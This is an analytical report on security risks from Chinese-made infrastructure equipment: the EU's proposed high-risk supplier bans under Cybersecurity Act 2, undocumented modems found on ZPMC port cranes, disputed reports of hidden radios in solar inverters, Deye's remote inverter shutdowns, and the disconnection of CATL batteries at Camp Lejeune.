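For telecom networks the ban is written into the proposal itself. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Proposal for a Regulation* (2026) list the key assets from which operators would have to remove high-risk suppliers' components:

| Network | Key assets | Time for removal |
|---|---|---|
| 5G | Core functions; the systems that run and coordinate network software; radio access network | At most 36 months |
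| Fixed | Core functions; management system; transport network; access network | For the Commission to set later |
| Satellite | Core functions; management system; encryption for control signals; ground stations | For the Commission to set later |

CSA2 covers the radio access network (the base stations), which makes it much stricter than Britain's abandoned compromise or Germany's agreement, both of which allowed Huawei radios to stay.

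The 36 months would run from the day the Commission publishes its list of high-risk suppliers for mobile networks. Before that, the law has to pass and the Commission must complete its checks, so the deadline is several years away. National authorities could then fine an operator up to 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the ban. The Commission could also update the list of key assets as technology changes, and Cullen International expects that these updates could add 6G.

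### Data centers and the other critical sectors

CSA2 would cover 18 critical sectors, according to the European Parliament's *Cybersecurity Act 2*, a summary of the proposal. The sectors come from NIS2, the EU's 2022 directive on the security of essential services, and include energy, transport, banking, health, water and digital infrastructure. Under NIS2, digital infrastructure includes cloud computing providers and data center service providers.

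Under its preamble, NIS2's data center category excludes facilities that a company owns and runs for its own purposes. An AI company that trained models only in its own facilities might therefore not be covered by the category, while a company that rents out computing power or space would be.

Outside telecom, CSA2 leaves any ban to the Commission, which would first have to identify a sector's key assets. It would consider how essential they are, what damage a failure or data theft could do, and whether only a few companies supply them. It could then prohibit high-risk suppliers' components in those assets, but only after weighing the economic effects and the availability of alternatives. The prohibition could cover information and communications technology and any component that contains it, which probably includes a networked cooling controller but not a simple pump.

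Short of a ban, the Commission could also require owners to disable remote access, separate parts of their networks, monitor traffic, have hardware and software tested, use vetted maintenance staff or buy from more than one supplier. Several of these measures directly address the manufacturer's access to the equipment and would cost far less than replacing it. Only the requirement to use several suppliers would help much if a manufacturer stopped delivering spare parts.

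The Commission has already acted against solar inverter suppliers from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, without waiting for the law, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission's decision to exclude suppliers of photovoltaic panel inverters*.

### The argument over cost and deadlines

CSA2 becomes law only if the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, agree on a text. On the day the proposal appeared, Connect Europe (2026), an association of telecom operators whose members make about 70 percent of the sector's investment, called on legislators to correct it.

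In September the chief executives of 17 European operators warned that the rules could cost the sector up to €40 billion, according to Euronews' *European telecoms execs push back against planned Huawei crackdown* (2026). They said the expense could use up the money needed for 5G and 6G and disrupt service, according to *Cybersecurity Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily.

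The Commission had published a lower estimate, predicting that removal would cost mobile operators €3.4 billion to €4.3 billion a year for five years, or €17 billion to €21.5 billion in total. The estimates may not be comparable, because the Commission counted mobile networks and the executives spoke of the whole sector. The Commission also predicted that CSA2 and its related reforms would save businesses up to €15.3 billion by simplifying other rules, but those savings would be spread across the economy, while operators would pay for the removal. The articles that impose the telecom ban provide no money for removal, unlike the American program for small carriers.

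The cost of a ban depends heavily on its deadline. Operators replace their radios periodically anyway, so a ban is expensive mainly when it forces them to discard equipment with years of use left. New radios also have to work with the rest of the network, and Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) pointed out that operators would pay for integration and testing as well as equipment.

In September, the European Parliament moved to cut the 36-month deadline for removing high-risk suppliers to two years, while Spain wanted up to four, according to El Español's *El Parlamento Europeo reduce a dos años el plazo* (2026). EU governments proposed making the 36 months flexible, depending on the level of risk, the state of the network and the available alternatives, in a text seen by Reuters and reported in Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*.

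Removal has been slow in both Britain and the United States, which is a reason to prefer the longer periods. Large European operators have more staff and stronger buying power than the small American carriers, but two years still looks very short for a country with Huawei equipment at most of its 5G sites, especially if operators across Europe order replacements from the same few manufacturers at once. The drawback of a longer deadline is that equipment the law treats as dangerous stays in use for longer.

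### Why governments dropped the naming of countries

The dispute over who should decide began earlier than the one over deadlines. The Council's progress report of May 22 recorded governments' concerns about the new framework, according to Jones Day's *EU Cybersecurity Act 2 advances amid member states concerns over EU competence* (2026). In a ministerial debate, Spain insisted that member states "must play a role in defining" supply-chain risks, and Portugal wanted them to keep a central role in assessing those risks. France asked for proportionate measures based on both technical and non-technical risks. Estonia was more concerned about who would control the designation of countries than opposed to designation itself. It wanted governments to take part consistently in identifying those countries, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high risk suppliers from ICT supply chains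 remains controversial*.

CSA2's legal basis is also disputed. The Commission based it on its power to regulate the single market, arguing that differing national rules fragment that market. CMS replied in *Building on shaky foundations* that the criteria for designating a country are "expressly geopolitical", which makes the single market a contentious basis for them. Under the EU treaties, national security is the member states' own responsibility. The Commission answered that governments would remain free to adopt stricter measures, but this does not help Spain, which wants to do less than CSA2 requires.

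The day after the proposal's publication, China's foreign ministry said that the plan lacked a factual basis and politicized cybersecurity, and warned that Beijing would take "necessary measures" to protect its companies' interests, according to MLex's *China pushes back on EU plan to phase out 'high-risk' ICT suppliers* (2026). At a World Trade Organization (WTO) meeting in Geneva in June, China asked the EU to delete or substantially change the provisions on countries of concern, non-technical risks and high-risk suppliers, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026).

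In late November the governments dropped the plan to designate countries because they feared economic retaliation from Beijing, according to Politico. The EU would still be able to ban or remove equipment from individual companies. Security assessments of whole sectors would take into account the risks posed by foreign countries, but there would be no official list of countries, according to *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China* (Kitson, 2026). As of early December this reported position was not yet law, and the governments still had to agree on a final text with the Parliament.

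### Naming countries or judging companies

The decision eases pressure on China as a whole more than on Huawei. Huawei remains the obvious candidate for a company-level ban, and the EU is still trying to remove Huawei's technology from critical systems. But the governments need a new way to identify high-risk suppliers, because CSA2 as proposed defined most of them by their link to a designated country.

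Under the original proposal, the Commission could, in exceptional circumstances, ban a specific foreign or foreign-controlled company whose components posed a significant non-technical risk to at least three member states. It would have to consult the governments and give the company a hearing. The ban would also cover every business the company controls. The version the governments have settled on may differ, but any rule that targets individual companies requires the Commission to make a case against each one.

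Supporters of naming countries argue that if the danger comes from Chinese law, it also applies to Huawei's Chinese competitors, so banning one company may only move sales to another. The European Commission argues that supply-chain security now depends on foreign interference and dependence on suppliers as well as the technical security of products. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, called the governments' decision problematic and suggested that refusing to name adversaries could weaken the EU's geopolitical influence.

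The operators' associations argued for leaving such decisions to national authorities. In *Connect Europe & GSMA Europe's views on the Revised Cybersecurity Act*, they said that these authorities already endorse operators' security measures, which include buying from several suppliers as the toolbox advised. Removing Huawei and ZTE would leave operators with fewer manufacturers to choose from, as Britain had feared. CSA2 as proposed would require the Commission to check for alternative suppliers before it imposes a ban in other sectors, but the telecom ban would apply without that check. Still, a national authority's approval of a network is weak reassurance when authorities disagree as much as Germany's and Spain's do.

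Chinese organizations have objected mainly to the lack of evidence against particular products. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU said in May that the restrictions were not based on a transparent, evidence-based method of assessing risk, according to Global Times. A spokesperson for China's trade promotion agency later said the plan went beyond what security required and conflicted with WTO rules (Global Times, *Chinese businesses warn EU's proposed cybersecurity and industrial bills violate WTO rules*, 2026). The first complaint is a fair description of the country route, under which no Chinese supplier could avoid the list by making a safer product. The second is harder to judge, because WTO agreements allow exceptions for essential security interests and governments dispute how far the exceptions extend.

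Company-by-company decisions would address the Chinese complaint only if the Commission examined factors that differ between companies, such as who controls a product's updates, whether the product's owner can block remote access, and how well the maker repairs flaws. If the Commission considered only a supplier's ownership and Chinese law, it would reach the same conclusion about every Chinese supplier and take longer to do so.

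For mobile networks the delay might be short, since only two Chinese manufacturers matter. It would be much longer in sectors such as energy or data centers, where many Chinese companies make parts and a new one can enter the market quickly. In those sectors the Commission would do better to start with measures that apply to all suppliers, such as disabling remote access, and reserve bans for equipment whose failure would cause serious harm.

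It is also uncertain whether dropping the list of countries will prevent retaliation. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU called the decision a positive development. But Beijing's January warning was about its companies' interests, and in June it objected both to the naming of countries and to the category of high-risk suppliers. A ban on Huawei alone could still provoke the retaliation the governments were trying to avoid.

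## Cellular modems on Chinese-built port cranes

Shanghai Zhenhua Heavy Industries (ZPMC), a Chinese state-owned manufacturer, built nearly 80 percent of the ship-to-shore cranes in American ports. These large cranes move containers between ship and dock. The American broadcaster NPR cited a White House count of over 200 Chinese-made cranes in American ports (McLaughlin, 2024).

In 2024, two House of Representatives committees disclosed that some ZPMC cranes had arrived with cellular modems that the ports had not ordered. The evidence of a communication channel is firmer than in the public case against Huawei, because Coast Guard inspectors found such modems themselves and published photographs. But nobody has shown that ZPMC or the Chinese government ever used one.

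### How a crane's controls fit together

A modern ship-to-shore crane is as tall as a 20-story building and can lift containers weighing up to 100 tons. The operator sits in a cabin that travels out over the ship. The spreader, a frame hanging from steel cables below the cabin, adjusts its length to fit a container and attaches to it.

A crane's movements depend on industrial computers called programmable logic controllers, which work with variable frequency drives that set the speed of the electric motors. Ordinary computers monitor the crane's thousands of devices. A crane traditionally has at least two of these computers, one in the cabin and one in an equipment room at the top, according to U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command's *Chinese Cranes Special Edition* (2025). Technicians also use these computers to reprogram the controllers, so an intruder who takes one over may be able to change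 how the crane behaves.

Ports have several reasons to connect these systems to outside networks. Some cranes have cameras that read container markings, which makes the port's inventory more accurate. On ZPMC cranes, this feature commonly comes from ABB, a Swiss engineering group, and works only if the crane sends its pictures to ABB over the internet for processing. Crane technicians often maintain the computers too, but few are trained in computer administration, so they ask the supplier to connect and help. They also install their own remote access, which can save them a slow elevator ride or a long climb.

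ABB also makes a wireless controller for ZPMC cranes. A technician on the ground can use it to override the operator in the cabin and control every function. The controller has security features, but the Coast Guard had not yet assessed them when it described the device in 2025.

ZPMC's remote service is therefore only one of several ways to access a crane's systems. A European supplier runs another, and port employees set up some of the others.

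### What the House investigation found

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party first made their concerns public in March 2024. The Select Committee's *Letter to DHS on CCP-Backed Company Operating at U.S. Ports* (2024) introduced a letter demanding answers from ZPMC. Investigators had learned of modems on crane components at one port and, according to the trade newsletter WTTL, of another in a second port's server room, which held the cranes' firewall and networking equipment. In all, the committees knew of more than a dozen modems.

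The committees' Republican majorities published their full report on September 12, 2024. Its findings about the modems are narrower than the headlines suggested:

- On some cranes, the modems were connected to computers running Linux, a common operating system.
- The purchase contracts did not include the modems. They belonged to a monitoring service that the ports had declined.
- Port staff found the modems already installed when they first inspected the cranes in China, in one case as early as 2017.
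- Port technicians knew about the modems and took them for diagnostic tools.

The report did not make clear who had installed the modems, and ZPMC denied responsibility. Matishak pointed out in *Chinese-made port cranes in US included 'backdoor' modems, House report says* that the report also did not specify the exact kind of modem.

The House report called the modems "a significant backdoor security vulnerability". "Undocumented communication device" is the safer term, because "backdoor" fits poorly where the port's own technicians had seen the device and thought they knew its purpose. The report also described cases in which port authorities had not known about the modems. Both accounts can be true if technicians saw the modems but did not tell the managers responsible for contracts and security.

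The modems may have an ordinary commercial explanation. *Covert entry* (Angell, 2024) reported that they were present even on cranes whose buyers had turned down remote monitoring, and a manufacturer may find it cheaper to build every crane the same way and leave the modem in place when a customer declines the service. That would not excuse leaving the modems out of the papers, since a port can't block or watch a connection its security staff don't know about.

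The investigation also found that ZPMC had openly and repeatedly asked ports for remote access to its cranes, saying this would help with monitoring and diagnosis. Some ports refused, but "many cave to the pressure", according to a passage reprinted in the House Committee on Homeland Security's *What They Are Saying* (2024). Refusing was hard for customers who wanted the lowest price or a good warranty. ZPMC was particularly interested in cranes on the West Coast. That could reflect the coast's military importance in a conflict over Taiwan, but the country's two busiest container ports are also there.

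The committees also found that the contracts did not prohibit ZPMC from installing backdoors or making changes that would allow unauthorized access. Ports can close this gap by requiring a full list of communication devices and banning any unapproved ones. A ban would not stop a determined intelligence service, but it would make an unapproved modem a breach of contract, and inspectors could check the cranes against the list.

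### What the committees inferred

The House report called it "highly likely" that the Chinese government had access to the source code of ZPMC's equipment. The investigators inferred this from the company's state ownership and its duties under Chinese law. They did not report seeing anyone in the Chinese government obtain or use the code.

U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command stated that Article 5 of China's Cybersecurity Law requires companies such as ZPMC to let the authorities review source code. Article 5 is a general promise that the state will monitor and counter threats to networks, and it does not mention source code. The authorities could still plausibly get access to the code, because a government that owns a manufacturer can give its managers orders without relying on that article. Access to the code would help an attacker find flaws, but it would not by itself provide a connection to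 a crane.

The committees' main conclusion was that ZPMC "could, if desired, serve as a Trojan horse" for the Chinese government and military. Many China hawks went further, believing that Beijing could disable most American cargo cranes, according to Axios' *Why China hawks care so much about cranes* (2024). The known modems don't support that broader claim, since investigators identified little more than a dozen of them in a national fleet of more than 200 Chinese-made cranes. A hostile firmware update or an attack through ordinary remote service might reach more cranes, but the committees presented no evidence that anyone had prepared one.

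The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that the FBI had found intelligence-gathering equipment in 2021 on a ship delivering ZPMC cranes to Baltimore. This is the nearest thing to public evidence of spying, but the equipment was reportedly aboard the ship and not inside a crane, so it is weak evidence about the cranes themselves.

### ABB's part and the companies' replies

The Swiss company ABB supplies control and electrical equipment for many ZPMC cranes. Under many of the contracts that the committees examined, outside suppliers sent critical internal components to ZPMC, whose staff installed them in China. A port could therefore specify a Swiss control system and still receive one that employees of a Chinese state company had installed. The Maritime Executive (2024) noted that critics also object to ZPMC shipping its cranes fully assembled. A port has less chance to see what goes into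 a crane if it receives it finished than if it supervises the assembly.

ABB responded that it sells its equipment to many crane manufacturers, including Chinese ones, which then sell the cranes to American ports. This accurately describes the trade but doesn't address who checks ABB's equipment after ZPMC installs it. ABB could do more than most suppliers because it knows how its systems should look and could inspect them again at the port before anyone connects them to a network.

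ZPMC denied in a company filing that it posed a threat to American national security, according to TheBlaze. It said its cranes created no cybersecurity risk for any port, and warned that reports published without a proper review of the facts could mislead the public. A claim of no risk is hard to believe for any large networked machine, and the Coast Guard has since documented many weaknesses in ZPMC's cranes.

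The American Association of Port Authorities said that it knew of no security breach caused by a crane at an American port, and the Coast Guard's inspections have not contradicted this. The association had also argued that cranes cannot track what cargo is, where it comes from or where it is going. This argument is less convincing for cranes with cameras. The Coast Guard warned that someone with access to the container-reading system could use it to study a port's inventory and general operations.

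### What Coast Guard inspectors found

The Coast Guard has done most of the government's technical work on the cranes. By February 2024 its cyber teams had assessed 92 of the more than 200 Chinese-made cranes or searched them for intruders, according to FreightWaves' *US targets Chinese-made container cranes in spy crackdown*. By 2025 they had completed 11 missions, some covering several cranes. *From Shanghai to the Shore* (Miltenberger, 2025), a talk by two team commanders at the DEF CON hacking conference, drew on more than 350 days of this work.

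The most serious modem described was on a spreader and did not appear in the electrical drawings. Modems of this kind were connected to a Linux device that fully controlled the spreader's technology, and their traffic bypassed the port's firewalls and monitoring systems. The Coast Guard concluded that an attacker could have used the connection to disrupt or stop the spreader, probably overriding the crane operator. The cranes did not need the modems for normal operation and no longer have them.

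Inspectors also saw modems that crane elevators use to call the emergency services if someone is trapped. These did not appear to be digitally connected to the rest of the crane. Counting modems is a poor way to measure the danger, because one in an elevator could let someone interfere with emergency calls, while one on a spreader could let them stop the unloading of a ship.

Rear Admiral Jay Vann, then head of Coast Guard Cyber Command, said inspectors had found no sign of tampering or malware on the cranes, according to Defense Daily's *Coast Guard Sees Cyber Vulnerabilities In Chinese-Built Port Cranes*. The weaknesses he described came from open connections meant for outside monitoring and maintenance. In May 2025, Murray repeated in *Modernization increases cybersecurity challenges in the Marine Transportation System (MTS)* that the teams had seen no active malicious activity.

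This is meaningful evidence, since the inspectors worked for a government with strong reason to publicize an attack. But it is limited because most of the missions looked for weaknesses, not intruders. Some teams also put their sensors inside the crane, on the switch that communicates directly with its machinery, while others monitored only the gateway to a network of several cranes, where they would not see traffic passing through a cellular modem. An attacker saving access for a war might also leave nothing to observe until then.

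Most of the problems the inspectors found had little to do with China. Some computers ran Windows XP or Windows 7, years after Microsoft stopped supporting them. Staff shared administrator passwords, reused old ones or never changed the factory settings. Some ports had left remote login services open to the public internet. With a few exceptions, the Coast Guard finds the same problems in other industrial systems. The remote access that technicians had added for convenience had all the common ones.

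These weaknesses could let attackers in without ZPMC's help. An intruder could trick an employee into revealing a password, enter the port's network and move to a monitoring computer. A criminal could then lock the computers and demand a ransom. Damaging or misdirecting the crane would require detailed knowledge of its controllers. ZPMC's staff would already have much of that knowledge, but the files that configure the controllers are often stored on the same vulnerable computers. A port that bought a Finnish crane but kept its old passwords would remove ZPMC's advantage and still be easy to attack.

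### The Coast Guard's security orders

On February 21, 2024, before the committees had disclosed the modems, President Biden signed an executive order on port cybersecurity. It gave the Coast Guard explicit authority to make ports and ships fix dangerous weaknesses, and it required ports and ships to report cyber incidents. The administration also planned to invest more than $20 billion in American ports over five years, according to Holland & Knight's *White House, U.S. Coast Guard Seek to Address Maritime Cyber Espionage* (2024). One part of that plan was to rebuild the country's ability to make cranes.

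The same day, the Coast Guard ordered owners and operators of Chinese-made cranes to take security measures. Its public notice, *Issuance of Maritime Security (MARSEC) Directive 105-4* (2024), said that the cranes "by design" allow remote control, servicing and programming, and cited intelligence about China's interest in disrupting American infrastructure. Earlier that month, American agencies had warned that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-backed hacking group, had hidden in some infrastructure networks for at least five years.

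The U.S. Coast Guard's *Issuance of Maritime Security (MARSEC) Directive 105-5* (2024) announced further requirements that November. The Coast Guard keeps the text of both directives secret. Crane owners must request copies from their local commander, show that they need the information and agree to protect it. The secrecy may keep useful details from attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the rules are strict enough. For example, outsiders cannot tell from the public notices whether a port must remove every undocumented modem or may disconnect some and leave them in place.

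The directives let ports keep their cranes, whereas the telecom program made small American carriers replace Huawei equipment. Keeping the cranes and securing them seems the better first step. A port can disconnect a modem, separate the crane's controls from the port's office network, and let the manufacturer connect only during repairs. These measures cost little compared with a new crane and also protect against attackers who have no connection to ZPMC. They do not protect a port that depends on ZPMC for spare parts or software repairs, and that dependence is the main security reason to look for other manufacturers.

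### The tariffs and their suspension

The United States has also tried to make Chinese cranes more expensive. In September 2024 the Biden administration imposed a 25 percent duty on them after a broad investigation of Chinese trade practices. The Trump administration then added a much larger duty based on a separate investigation of China's dominance in shipping and shipbuilding.

The *Notice of Modification and Proposed Modification of Section 301 Action* (2025), from the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), set an additional 100 percent duty on ship-to-shore cranes from November 9, 2025. Together with the earlier duty, this would more than double the import price of a Chinese crane. USTR exempted cranes ordered before April 17, 2025, if they reach the United States before April 18, 2027.

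The duty applied for one day. The United States suspended it for one year from November 10, 2025, after Trump and Xi Jinping reached a trade agreement (JD Supra, *Port-Entry Fees on Pause*). In November 2026, USTR extended the suspension through January 9, 2027 (Schuler, 2026, *U.S. Formalizes Two-Month Extension of China Ship Port Fee Suspension*). The duty could return on January 10 unless USTR acts again. The suspension does not cover the 25 percent duty of 2024, which came from the other investigation.

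China has matched the extension by delaying its own port fees on American-linked ships and a planned investigation into shipping and shipbuilding, according to The Maritime Executive's *China Follows US in Continuing Suspension of Fees on Shipping* (2026). The crane duty has become part of a wider trade bargain, and its timing no longer depends on any assessment of the danger from cranes. USTR had listed gaining leverage over China and reducing American dependence among its reasons for imposing the duty. Some commenters on the latest extension asked USTR to separate the duties on cargo equipment from the fees on ships.

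The duty is also poorly targeted at modems. During the 2025 consultation, some companies and organizations asked USTR to distinguish cranes with Chinese information technology from cranes without it. USTR refused because it objected to unfairly priced Chinese steelwork as well as to Chinese electronics. A port therefore has no tariff incentive to buy a steel structure from ZPMC and have another company install the controls in the United States, even though this would remove ZPMC's best opportunity to add a hidden device.

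### The price and supply of other cranes

ZPMC won its market largely by charging less than its competitors. U.S. Coast Guard Cyber Command attributed its low prices to cheaper labor and subsidized materials such as steel. A port saves money immediately by buying ZPMC cranes, while the security risk is uncertain and would fall partly on the rest of the country. Crane purchases are large enough for price differences to matter. The terminal operator DP World finished a £60 million investment in cranes at the British port of Southampton in October 2026, according to *Southampton completes £60m crane investment* (Strong, 2026).

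The main alternatives to ZPMC include Konecranes of Finland, Mitsui E&S of Japan and Liebherr, which has German origins but builds its container cranes in Ireland. American ports can operate without ZPMC. Savannah, one of the country's busiest container ports, relies on Konecranes for its ship-to-shore cranes. But the alternatives could not quickly replace ZPMC everywhere. Van der Poel (2026) writes in *STS 2025 order book & trends* that deliveries in 2025 still showed a very high dependence on Chinese manufacturers that "is not easily turned around".

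Buying from a non-Chinese brand may not avoid Chinese parts either. USTR's original proposal for the 100 percent duty covered any crane made with Chinese components, wherever the manufacturer was based. Such a rule could also raise the price of some cranes that Washington wants ports to buy. In late November 2026, USTR proposed new tariffs on China, the European Union and Southeast Asia, according to The Maritime Executive's *Trump Administration Proposes New Tariffs on China, EU and SE Asia* (2026). If these apply to cranes, the Finnish and Irish cranes would also become more expensive.

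American production depends on Mitsui E&S. Its California subsidiary, Paceco, announced in February 2024 that it planned to make cranes in the United States for the first time in about 30 years. It had not yet chosen a site or its manufacturing partners. Matishak reported that in September Rob Silvers, a senior official at the Department of Homeland Security, described the project as a way to secure a reliable supply "in the long run". A new factory would have to find skilled workers and suppliers while competing with ZPMC, which already builds most of the world's cranes. Without lasting tariffs, subsidies or guaranteed orders, it would probably struggle to match ZPMC's prices. Investors can't rely much on a duty that the government renews or suspends every few months.

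Canada's government has also undertaken a review of Chinese-built cranes. The country's major container ports, including Vancouver and Halifax, use ZPMC equipment and would buy replacements from the same few manufacturers as American ports.

Cranes can work for decades, so even a port that switched suppliers today would keep some ZPMC cranes for many years. The port could begin by replacing the computers and controllers, which age faster than the steel. That would cost less than a new crane and remove the outdated software that inspectors found. The port would still need ZPMC or another capable supplier for some mechanical parts, but it could choose who installs the new electronics and inspect their work before connecting the crane to anything.

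## Communication devices reported in Chinese solar inverters and batteries

The public learned of unexplained communication devices in Chinese solar inverters from a news story with two unnamed sources. The American government sent its follow-up analysis to energy companies but did not publish it. By contrast, Coast Guard inspectors published photographs of the modems they found on port cranes. The inverter story still added to the pressure for restrictions, partly because Chinese manufacturers supply most of Europe's inverters and can access many of them over the internet.

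### What inverters do and why they are online

An inverter converts direct current into alternating current, matches its output to the grid's voltage and frequency, and disconnects if either moves outside set limits. *Inverter supply chains and cybersecurity* (2026), a commentary by the International Energy Agency, describes inverters as the control points of solar and battery installations. They monitor performance and coordinate with nearby equipment such as car chargers and heat pumps. Solar panels supply nearly 9 percent of the world's electricity and need inverters to feed the grid.

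Most modern inverters are online for maintenance and updates, but also because owners want to see how much power they are producing and grid operators sometimes need solar plants to cut their output. Christoph Podewils, head of the European Solar Manufacturing Council (ESMC), a lobby group for European manufacturers, said that all inverter companies have "something like a kill switch", according to DW's *Why the EU sees Chinese solar tech as a major security risk* (2026). It is normally used for safety or to keep the grid stable.

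Large solar farms usually have professional staff and a firewall. A home inverter more often connects through the household's router to the manufacturer's cloud service, which collects data and can send commands to many homes at once. The security company Forescout found around 35,000 solar devices exposed to the internet worldwide, 76 percent of them in Europe, according to PV Tech's *Is Europe ready to tackle solar cybersecurity risks*. An attacker could try to break into these devices without the manufacturer's help.

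### The Reuters report of May 2025

On May 14, 2025, Reuters reported that American energy officials were reassessing the risk from Chinese-made inverters. Two anonymous people familiar with the matter said that some Chinese solar inverters contained communication devices not listed in the product documents. They said the devices were found by American experts who take apart grid equipment to look for security problems.

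One of the two said that over the previous nine months experts had also found undocumented communication devices, including cellular radios, in some batteries from several Chinese suppliers. The story mentioned cellular radios only in the batteries and did not say what kind of device the inverters contained.

The sources would not name the manufacturers or say how many devices the experts had found. Reuters could not determine how many inverters and batteries the experts had examined. Without those numbers, it is unclear how common the devices were.

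The sources said the devices could let someone get around a firewall, with potentially catastrophic consequences, and one called this "a built-in way to physically destroy the grid." That conclusion went well beyond the finding, because the story offered no evidence that the devices could send commands to the inverter's controls, that someone abroad could operate them, or that they were in enough inverters to threaten the grid.

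The Department of Energy neither confirmed nor denied the finding. A spokesperson said manufacturers often fail to disclose and document what their products can do. Such functions "may not have malicious intent", the spokesperson said, but buyers need to know about them. The department was working on contract terms and on inventories of the software in each product. Such an inventory could reveal an unexpected program that runs a radio, but a buyer would need a hardware list to know whether the radio was there.

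Huawei, the world's largest inverter supplier, declined to comment. It had left the American inverter market in 2019. China's embassy in Washington objected to "the generalization of the concept of national security", according to pv magazine India. The magazine said it could not verify the Reuters report.

Schneier found the story heavy on innuendo and asked for more details and credible, named sources. Many of the public commenters also had something to gain. The Reuters story quoted a cybersecurity director at SolarEdge, an Israeli competitor of the Chinese manufacturers. PV Tech's *‘Rogue’ devices found in Chinese solar inverters raises cybersecurity alarm in Europe* (2025) reports that the head of the American solar industry's trade association called the report another reason for Congress to keep tax credits for domestic factories. ESMC's members would sell more inverters if Europe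 excluded Chinese ones. These commercial interests don't make the commenters wrong about the technology, but none of them claimed to have seen the devices.

### What the government published and found afterward

Later that May, a Danish industry group, Green Power Denmark, reported the discovery of unexplained electronic components in equipment that Denmark had imported for its energy supply network. The Independent's *US issues solar panel spy warning* mentioned the discovery but did not say that the components could communicate or came from China, so its account adds little to the evidence against Chinese inverters.

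The same article covered a four-page advisory that the US Federal Highway Administration issued on August 20, 2025. The advisory warned about "undocumented cellular radios" in inverters and batteries that power road signs, traffic cameras, weather stations and vehicle chargers. It told highway agencies to list their inverters, scan them for unexpected radio signals, and disable or remove any undocumented radios. The Department of Transportation said that the advisory "summarizes public and unclassified reporting", so it may have drawn on the Reuters story and should not count as independent confirmation of it.

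The Department of Energy then examined a stated number of devices, as critics of the story had wanted. Its national laboratories inspected "approximately 30 inverters", according to *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026) in pv magazine, which had seen the department's report. Two had communications that differed from their official documents. The department judged both discrepancies "non-malicious" and "non-intentional", and found "no definitive evidence" of malicious wireless functions. It also noted that documents often describe only the communications that are switched on, according to pv magazine India's *U.S. authorities find no definitive evidence of hidden devices* (2026). A radio installed but left inactive could therefore be missing from the documents without anyone having meant to hide it.

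In February 2026 Reuters also saw the analysis and reported that officials had found no evidence of malicious communication equipment. The department had given the analysis to some energy companies but had not released it publicly.

This is the best evidence so far, and it weakens the alarming reading of the 2025 story. The two discrepancies might be the devices behind the story, which would mean the sources described a real find but overstated its meaning. But 30 inverters is a small sample. If one Chinese inverter in ten contained a malicious radio and the laboratories had picked their units at random, they would have had about a 4 percent chance of finding none. If one in a hundred did, that chance would be about 74 percent. The result is evidence against malicious devices in a large share of inverters, but it is little evidence against rare ones or ones installed only in equipment for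 a chosen customer. It also doesn't show what the experts found in the batteries.

One reader of Schneier's blog pointed out that a cellular radio in the United States has to use an American carrier's network, so the carrier could see it connecting even if the final destination was unclear. The carrier would not detect a radio that did not transmit until someone needed it.

The United States banned new models of foreign-made inverters in July 2026 despite the finding. The FCC's *Addition of Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026) cites the inverters' remote connections and the lack of a secure American supply chain as reasons for the ban.

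### The shutdown of Deye inverters

In November 2024, six months before the Reuters story, inverters built by the Chinese manufacturer Deye stopped working in the United States and displayed a message telling their owners to contact a dealer. The shutdown involved no hidden radio. BornCity's *Deye deactivates solar inverters in USA, UK and Pakistan*, an article on a German technology blog, dated it to November 15 and linked it to a dispute over sales rights. The American company Sol-Ark had held exclusive rights to sell Deye-built inverters in the United States since 2018. Other companies were selling Deye-branded units there, and Sol-Ark had gone to court to enforce its contract.

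Deye denied controlling the inverters remotely. In a statement quoted in heise online's *Photovoltaics*, it said that "a few" devices, all in the United States, had displayed a warning. According to Deye, its inverters regularly check whether they are authorized, and the warning appears automatically when the check fails. It said its distributors' contracts forbade American sales of products without the required safety certification, and that using uncertified products could be dangerous.

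Other accounts conflict with Deye's on how far the shutdown spread. The on-screen message named Pakistan and Britain as well as the United States, and BornCity collected reports from Canada, Puerto Rico and Panama. An owner in Costa Rica wrote in an unverified comment under the article that a European model had shut down there too, leaving the house without power or water for 16 days until Deye supplied a code to unlock it.

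Sol-Ark said it had no control over Deye's actions and that its own brand was unaffected. It offered the affected owners replacement inverters at a discount.

Whether someone at Deye sent a command or the devices ran a check programmed earlier, Deye had given itself a way to stop equipment that its customers had already paid for, over a question of sales territory or certification. BornCity understood that inverters without an internet connection kept working, which suggests that the check depended on Deye's servers. If so, Deye could change the result for a whole country by editing a database. No one has offered evidence that the Chinese government was involved.

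Deye's updates have also stopped inverters in Germany, where many households have small plug-in solar systems on their balconies. According to heise online's *Balcony power plants*, an automatic firmware update reached these devices even when owners had blocked a particular internet address with their firewall. Some systems then stopped feeding in electricity, apparently most often those without an external safety relay. German standards require such a relay, but Deye's small inverters had lacked one, and the company had been supplying it as a separate box. The update may therefore have been enforcing a safety rule. Blocking one address is still a poor defense when the device has other ways to contact its manufacturer.

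### CATL batteries at a Marine Corps base

The best-known removal of Chinese batteries in the United States, at the Marine Corps base Camp Lejeune in North Carolina, did not follow a technical finding. Duke Energy, an American utility, had installed an 11-megawatt battery there from the Chinese manufacturer CATL. Marine Corps Base Camp Lejeune's *Battery Energy Storage System ribbon cutting* called it the largest battery system in the state. It stored power beside a 13-megawatt solar plant that Duke ran on land leased from the base.

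Duke disconnected the battery in December 2023 after lawmakers and outside experts objected to CATL's links with the Chinese Communist Party (Martina, 2023, *Duke Energy disconnects CATL batteries from Marine Corps base Camp Lejeune*, Reuters). Senator Marco Rubio and colleagues had told the defense secretary in a letter that a company backed by the Party should have no presence on a base that trains Marines for a possible war with China.

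Duke said it did not believe the equipment was a threat, according to Energy-Storage.news' *CATL battery storage unit disconnected at Marine Corps installation*. The batteries were connected to the utility's own protected system, not the base's computer network. CATL called the accusations "false and misleading." It said its products sold in the United States contained only "passive" devices, which did not transmit data or let CATL control the products. It also said other companies built its batteries into complete systems and connected those to the grid.

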